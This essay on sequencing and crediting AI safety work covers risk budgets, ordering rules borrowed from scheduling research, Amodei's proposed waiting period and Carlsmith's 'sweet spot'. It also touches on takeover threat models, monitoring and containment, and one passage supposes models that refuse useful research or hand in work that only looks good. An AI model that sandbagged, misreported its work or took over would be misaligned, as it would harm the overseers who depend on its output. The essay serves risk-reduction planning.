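Counting safety work at half its claimed risk reduction is easy, but no single discount is right for every kind of work. In the carbon market, the share of credits that reflected real emissions cuts ranged from zero to 68 percent, depending on the type of project. A developer that expects its claim to be halved can also double the claim to cancel the discount. And because a discount never makes a credit negative, harmful work still earns some credit.

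Waiting for verification looks best in the table because the developer learns whether the safety task worked before deciding how many other tasks to run, but that result assumes a perfect check. If the check passes a harmful output, the total is 272, the same as with full credit in advance. The rule also favours work that people can test quickly, so developers might do many security repairs and neglect alignment research.

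The gross cap doesn't depend on anyone verifying the reduction. It lets the developer run the safety task and all ten ordinary tasks, but not an eleventh, so the safety task can offset its own risk but not much more. If the output is useless, the total is 230, which is over the limit but under the cap. If the output is harmful, the total rises to 250, and the cap doesn't prevent this because gross risk excludes any damage the output does to later tasks.

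The level of the cap is also hard to justify. With a cap of 200, the rule gives no credit, and with a cap of 250, it allows the eleventh task.

I would use verified credit for security repairs, and the gross cap for alignment research that nobody can check in time. In both cases, someone other than the developer should set the numbers before the developer proposes its safety tasks.

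## When safety tasks should be done first

The developer has to decide when to do safety work, however a risk limit credits it. In the earlier example, the total risk was 4.54 percent with safety task S first and 6.86 percent with S last. Doing safety work first is always best under simple assumptions, but those assumptions fail in several realistic cases, and in some of them the developer should wait.

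### Swapping neighbours

Take any plan in which a safety task comes directly after an ordinary task. Let a be the hazard of the ordinary task and s the hazard of the safety task. The safety task's output multiplies every later hazard by m, which is less than 1. The chance of getting through the pair is:

- (1 − a)(1 − s) with the ordinary task first
- (1 − s)(1 − ma) with the safety task first

Since ma is smaller than a, the risk from the pair is lower with the safety task first. The order doesn't change the hazards of the tasks before the pair, or of those after it, because by then the developer has the safety task's output either way. The swap therefore lowers the total risk, and repeating it moves the safety task to the front of the plan.

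In the example, moving S ahead of B reduces the total risk twice as much as moving it ahead of A, because B is twice as dangerous. A developer who can't do the safety task first should at least do it before the most dangerous tasks.

The proof assumes that the developer will do the safety task at some point, that its output is sound, and that s and m are the same whenever it runs. It doesn't show that the task is worth running. But under these assumptions, if the task wouldn't reduce risk by more than it adds when run first, it wouldn't do so later either, because less risk would remain for it to reduce.

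### Which safety task goes first

Suppose the developer has two safety tasks with small hazards h₁ and h₂, which remove proportions r₁ and r₂ of all later risk, including each other's. The ordinary tasks carry a risk of L. Small hazards can simply be added, so the total is:

- h₁ + (1 − r₁)h₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)L with task 1 first
- h₂ + (1 − r₂)h₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)L with task 2 first

The last terms are equal. Comparing the rest shows that task 1 should go first if h₁/r₁ is smaller than h₂/r₂. The task with the lowest execution hazard per unit of proportional reduction should therefore go first.

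The table applies it to three safety tasks, with 200 microdooms of ordinary work to follow. The numbers are illustrative.

| Safety task | Hazard (microdooms) | Later risk removed | Hazard ÷ reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 8 | 40% | 20 |
| Alignment project | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Small security repair | 3 | 5% | 60 |

In this order, the plan carries a risk of 77.9 microdooms. Starting with the lowest hazard gives 79.0, and starting with the largest reduction gives 81.9. These differences are small compared with the increase from leaving all three safety tasks until after the ordinary work, which brings the total to 220.9. If the safety tasks reduce the risk from the ordinary work but not from one another, their order makes no difference.

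The ratio is also a break-even point. The monitoring tool has a ratio of 20, so it removes more risk than it adds if more than 20 microdooms lie ahead. An ordinary task removes no risk, so it should come after every safety task. A task that raises later hazards, such as training a more capable model, should come even later.

### The same problem in scheduling research

Researchers worked out this rule in the 1960s for a different problem, in which an inspector tests the parts of a machine one at a time and stops at the first faulty part, because one fault means the machine doesn't work. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, explain that the order with the lowest average cost starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of finding a fault. The cost corresponds to the execution hazard. The chance of finding a fault corresponds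 to the proportional reduction, because finding one spares the inspector the cost of all later tests.

The comparison also shows that the rule stops working when safety tasks overlap by repairing the same weaknesses. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that the similar problem of ordering tests whose results depend on one another is computationally hard, although one method never costs more than four times the minimum. A developer with a short list can still find the best order, since ten tasks have only about 3.6 million possible orders and a computer can try them all, but estimating the overlaps is harder.

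Agnetis and colleagues also prove that a deadline is the only reason to run tests at the same time. If the developer runs the monitoring tool and the alignment project in parallel, the project loses the tool's protection and carries 20 microdooms instead of 12.

With a deadline, the simple ratio rule can go badly wrong, because it can give a whole round of work to a safe task that barely reduces later risk. Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that the developer has time for two rounds of at most two tasks each. One task has no hazard and removes 10 percent of later risk, one carries 1 microdoom and removes 90 percent, and one carries 10 microdooms and removes 10 percent. The rule favours running the hazard-free task alone first, so the other two have to run together, for a total of 9.9 microdooms. Running the first two together and the most dangerous one afterwards gives a total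 of only 1.9.

A different branch of scheduling research studies activities that change how fast a machine works. *Machine scheduling with a rate-modifying activity* (2001) is about when an electronics assembly line should carry out such an activity, since jobs take a different amount of time before and after it. Lodree and Geiger (2010), in *A note on the optimal sequence position for a rate-modifying activity*, add fatigue, so that workers slow down as they go on and a rest break restores them. Under certain conditions, the best time for the break is the middle of the sequence.

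Some safety work has a temporary benefit and needs to be repeated. Suppose a monitoring tool goes out of date as the developer's systems change, so that six tasks in a row carry 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 microdooms, or 21 in total. Updating the tool brings the risk of the next task back down to 1 microdoom. An update before the first task achieves nothing, because the tool is still current, but an update after the third task lowers the total to 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 12. *Optimal sequence for single server scheduling incorporating a rate-modifying activity* (Kim and Kim, 2022) covers the case where jobs deteriorate at different rates, which is probably closer to how safeguards wear out.

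So a new safeguard should go first, but its maintenance should be spread over the plan.

### When waiting wins

The swapping proof also fails if the safety task itself gets better with time. Suppose that after a delay S has a hazard of 0.3 percent instead of 1, and its output multiplies later hazards by 0.4 instead of 0.6. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| Plan | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Original S, A, B | 4.54% |
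| A, improved S, B | 3.86% |
| B, improved S, A | 5.05% |
| Idle wait, improved S, A, B | 2.68% |

Doing A first is better than starting with the original S, but doing B first is worse because B is too dangerous to run unprotected. When hazards are small, S should wait for another task if the resulting improvement to S is worth more than the protection lost by running that task first. For A, the improvement is worth about 1.5 percentage points and the lost protection is about 0.8.

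Waiting is clearly worthwhile only with both improvements. If just the hazard of S fell, doing A first would give a total of 4.64 percent. If just its effect improved, the total would be 4.53 percent, almost the same as not waiting.

The last row gives the lowest risk, but it applies only if S improves without A, for example because engineers use the time to repair the test environment. If S improves because of something the developer learns from A, the developer must run A first. An idle wait also costs money and may let rivals get ahead.

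### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on early and late work

Toby Ord considers a version of this choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argues that "nearsightedness" favours working later, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk, choose the wrong approach, or do something that better tools would later have made easy.

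Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord lists changing course, improving one's own abilities, and attracting more people or money. Long chains of research also need an early start because each step depends on the one before, though Ord is least sure how much this matters. He thinks it plausible that specific research was then worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

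Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replies that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive favours some direct work now. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it. If it arrives early, few will have, so each extra bit of work matters more. He compares the value of preparing for AI within 20 years with the value of preparing for AI 20 to 70 years away:

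Value ratio = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total work (later ÷ sooner)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each term. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the early scenario was much less likely. Under a second model, in which work today attracts more work later, work on the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Each quantity had only five to eight estimates, which varied widely, so neither result is strong evidence.

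The reasoning still applies when the delays are months instead of decades. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that dangerous abilities will arrive with a model due in three months, and a 70 percent chance that they will arrive with one due in nine. If safety work accumulates steadily, three times as much will be ready for the later model. With logarithmic returns, extra work on the earlier model is then worth 0.3/0.7 × 3, or about 1.3, times as much as extra work on the later one. Nearsightedness also favors work on the earlier model, since the developer knows more about it.

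Ord's advice to improve one's own abilities first also applies well to AI developers. For them, it means better containment and better ways to test models and check research, which are useful whichever danger turns up.

### The sweet spot

A stronger model can do better safety work, but it may also be more dangerous to use. Suppose 200 microdooms lie ahead and the developer can give the same safety project to any of three models.

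| Model | Hazard of the project (microdooms) | Later risk removed | Net entry (microdooms) | Hazard ÷ reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1% | −1 | 100 |
| Middling | 10 | 30% | −50 | 33 |
| Strong | 150 | 60% | +30 | 250 |

In this illustration, the hazard from safety work per unit of reduction first falls as models become useful, then rises as they become dangerous. Nobody has measured the real curve. It might only rise, only fall, or have several dips for different kinds of work.

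Carlsmith calls the middle range the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". Models in this range are capable enough to radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken against them. He suggests that if developers can pause for only a limited time, they should do it in this range, because earlier models are less help with safety work and later ones could take over.

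Better precautions can widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them, which is another reason to start with monitoring and security. Different kinds of safety work may also have different sweet spots. For example, AI might be able to help rivals negotiate an agreement before it can do good alignment research.

Carlsmith isn't sure that developers will benefit from a sweet spot. There may not be one if the abilities that make AI very useful for safety also let it take over. Progress may be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot before they can do much. They may have suitable models but be unable to get good safety work out of them. They may also fail to recognise when they are in the sweet spot. I think this last worry is especially serious for a budget, because the developer would need to know both the hazard and the benefit of a model it had only just trained.

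He also questions whether restraint is in limited supply. Practice at slowing down could make it easier to slow down again. If a developer moves quickly towards the danger and promises to slow down at the last moment, people have good reason to doubt that it will.

Carlsmith calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. AI systems could continue doing safety work there, but only after enough progress in giving them good motives.

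A developer can switch off a model that refuses to do useful research or turns in work that only looks good, but the later risk that the work was supposed to reduce remains. If the plan assumed that safety work would cut the risk from 200 microdooms to 150, and the work produces nothing, a developer who keeps to the original timetable faces the full 200. The developer should therefore decide when to start the dangerous tasks based on the results of the safety work, not on a date.

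### Starting early and relying on the result later

An early output affects more tasks than a late one, whether it helps or harms. If S comes first, a sound output lowers the total risk by 1.38 percentage points and a flawed one raises it by 3.81. If S comes between A and B, the figures are 0.61 and 2.88. Moving S later reduces the harm but loses more than half of the benefit.

A better response is often to start S early but wait before relying on its output. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that S has a 30 percent chance of producing a flawed output. A perfect check would find any flaw but would take as long as task A.

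| What the developer does | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Skips S | 5.92% |
| Runs S and uses the output at once | 6.09% |
| Runs S, does A without the output while checking it, then uses it for B if it passes | 5.77% |
| Runs S and waits for the check before doing A and B | 5.23% |

If the developer holds back S's output until B, that is enough to make S worth running. Starting S early matters because checking its output takes time. A developer who began S after A would have no checked output ready for B, and would have to delay B or do it without S's protection.

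How easily a developer can start a safety task without relying on its output depends on what that output is. A new monitoring tool can run alongside the old one while engineers keep reading the logs. If the new tool turns out to be useless, the developer has taken on little risk beyond that of building it. A new training method is harder to try without relying on it, because the developer has to train a model with it to see whether it works. But the developer can still keep that model away from important systems until the tests are finished.

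### Checkable research before conceptual research

A better check makes every later safety task more valuable. The ordering rule leaves this out because it counts only a task's effect on later hazards. A tool that finds errors in AI research may not make any ordinary task safer, in which case the rule would put it last.

Suppose a conceptual alignment project has the same hazard and effects as S but a 40 percent chance of being flawed. Total risk without the project is 5.92 percent. If the developer's check is right 77 percent of the time, running the project raises total risk to 6.05 percent, so the developer should skip it. If the check is right 90 percent of the time, running the project lowers total risk to 5.72 percent. Improving the check from 77 to 90 percent therefore reduces risk by about 0.2 percentage points compared with skipping the project, and by more if other projects follow.

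Carlsmith similarly argues for automating empirical research before conceptual research, because people can test empirical results with further experiments. He would have AI systems do a huge amount of this work to improve the tools for judging the rest. They could study how training generalises to new situations, look inside models, and test ways to detect scheming or to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

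Empirical work can also produce evidence of danger. If it shows that alignment is harder than people hoped, it strengthens the case for a longer delay, even if it yields no method.

With this order, work on a conceptual problem that takes a long chain of steps to solve may start too late, because it waits until the checks are good enough. A developer can have people start on such problems while AI does the empirical work. It could also let AI explore them, as long as nobody relies on the answers yet.

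Carlsmith notes that people could evaluate research as it comes out and step in when they find a problem, rather than pausing it at every step to check it. This fits with starting the work early and relying on it later, but it exposes the developer to the hazard of the research that continues in the meantime.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as one of five principles for legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A developer with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, which would allow time for safety work at a critical point. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

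Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment and could lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The commitment quoted by Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research to improve future models' capabilities. The new model could therefore do safety research from the first day, while older models continue capabilities research.

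Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Studying those models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He wants the time now because he thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. His argument resembles Carlsmith's for saving restraint until the sweet spot.

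NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants developers to spend the extra time on operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The ordering argument suggests starting with operational excellence, which includes better monitoring and sandboxes, because these improvements make the rest of the work safer. Meanwhile, people and older models could test the new model before it gets much access. The new model could then do work whose results can be clearly checked, such as finding flaws in the developer's own systems, and later alignment research.

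Fourteen days is long enough for some useful experiments. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study worked for five days, and the largest teams in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked for a week. But experiments of that length would leave only a week or so for checking the results. In 60 to 90 days, a developer could also test whether the gains survive further training, which Chen and colleagues did not test. Some problems take longer still. OpenAI published its explanation of GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research about three months after noticing the problem.

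The wait would delay dangerous capabilities by more or less than its own length, depending on how often it applies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
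| 14 days for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

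Gan's model gives a very rough estimate of how much a delay might reduce risk. If each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, a four-week delay lowers a 75 percent risk to about 72 percent, and a delay of 3.5 to 5 months lowers it to between 59 and 64 percent. These estimates depend on Gan's assumed rate and on developers using the extra months for safety, and they leave out the hazard during those months.

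The waiting rule itself restricts capabilities research but doesn't require any safety research. A developer could comply by selling the new model to customers and doing nothing else while it waits.

Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models remain once AI takes over AI research, the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland thinks the waiting period is a promising idea but that making the risk very small would take many years. A short wait can still be useful. A developer that spends two weeks repairing its own systems gets most of the benefit of those repairs, while one that hopes to solve alignment in that time probably gets very little.

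### What rivals change

The analysis so far has ignored rival developers. In the idle-wait example, waiting for an improved S lowered the total risk from 4.54 to 2.68 percent. If waiting also adds about 1.9 percentage points or more to the chance that a rival causes a catastrophe, that advantage disappears.

Risk from rivals counts against waiting only to the extent that waiting increases it. A rival may carry out its dangerous tasks whatever the developer does, in which case the risk from them is the same whether or not the developer waits. Waiting adds risk if it lets a more reckless rival take the lead, or if it makes others hurry because they see a chance to catch up. It may also reduce risk, if a rival feels less pressure and slows down too.

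Rivals strengthen the case for doing shareable safety work early. If S produces a method that other companies can use, it protects their tasks as well as the developer's own, and each month of delay leaves more of those tasks unprotected. Rivals also weaken the case for waiting until S improves, and they leave less time to check S. But checking matters more, because a flawed method would do more harm if everyone adopted it.

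A developer that is ahead of its competitors can use some of its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can delay only as long as the lead lasts without falling behind, so a company that is six months ahead and uses five of those months before its models can do useful safety research has only one month left once they can. A developer could also drop out of the race and use its resources for safety research that benefits everyone, but the companies still racing would continue to create risk.

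Carlsmith gives an example in which a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the first country expects its competitor to rush, it has a reason to rush as well. But if it expects the competitor to go slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so it may well prefer to go slowly too. Both countries could then go slowly without being forced to, as long as each believes the other will.

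A legally required waiting period would give companies in one country that assurance, but it would do less about rivals abroad. Lifland argues that the US lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks safety requires, so a long wait would probably need an international agreement. A wait of 60 to 90 days requires a much smaller lead, but the waits for successive models add up.
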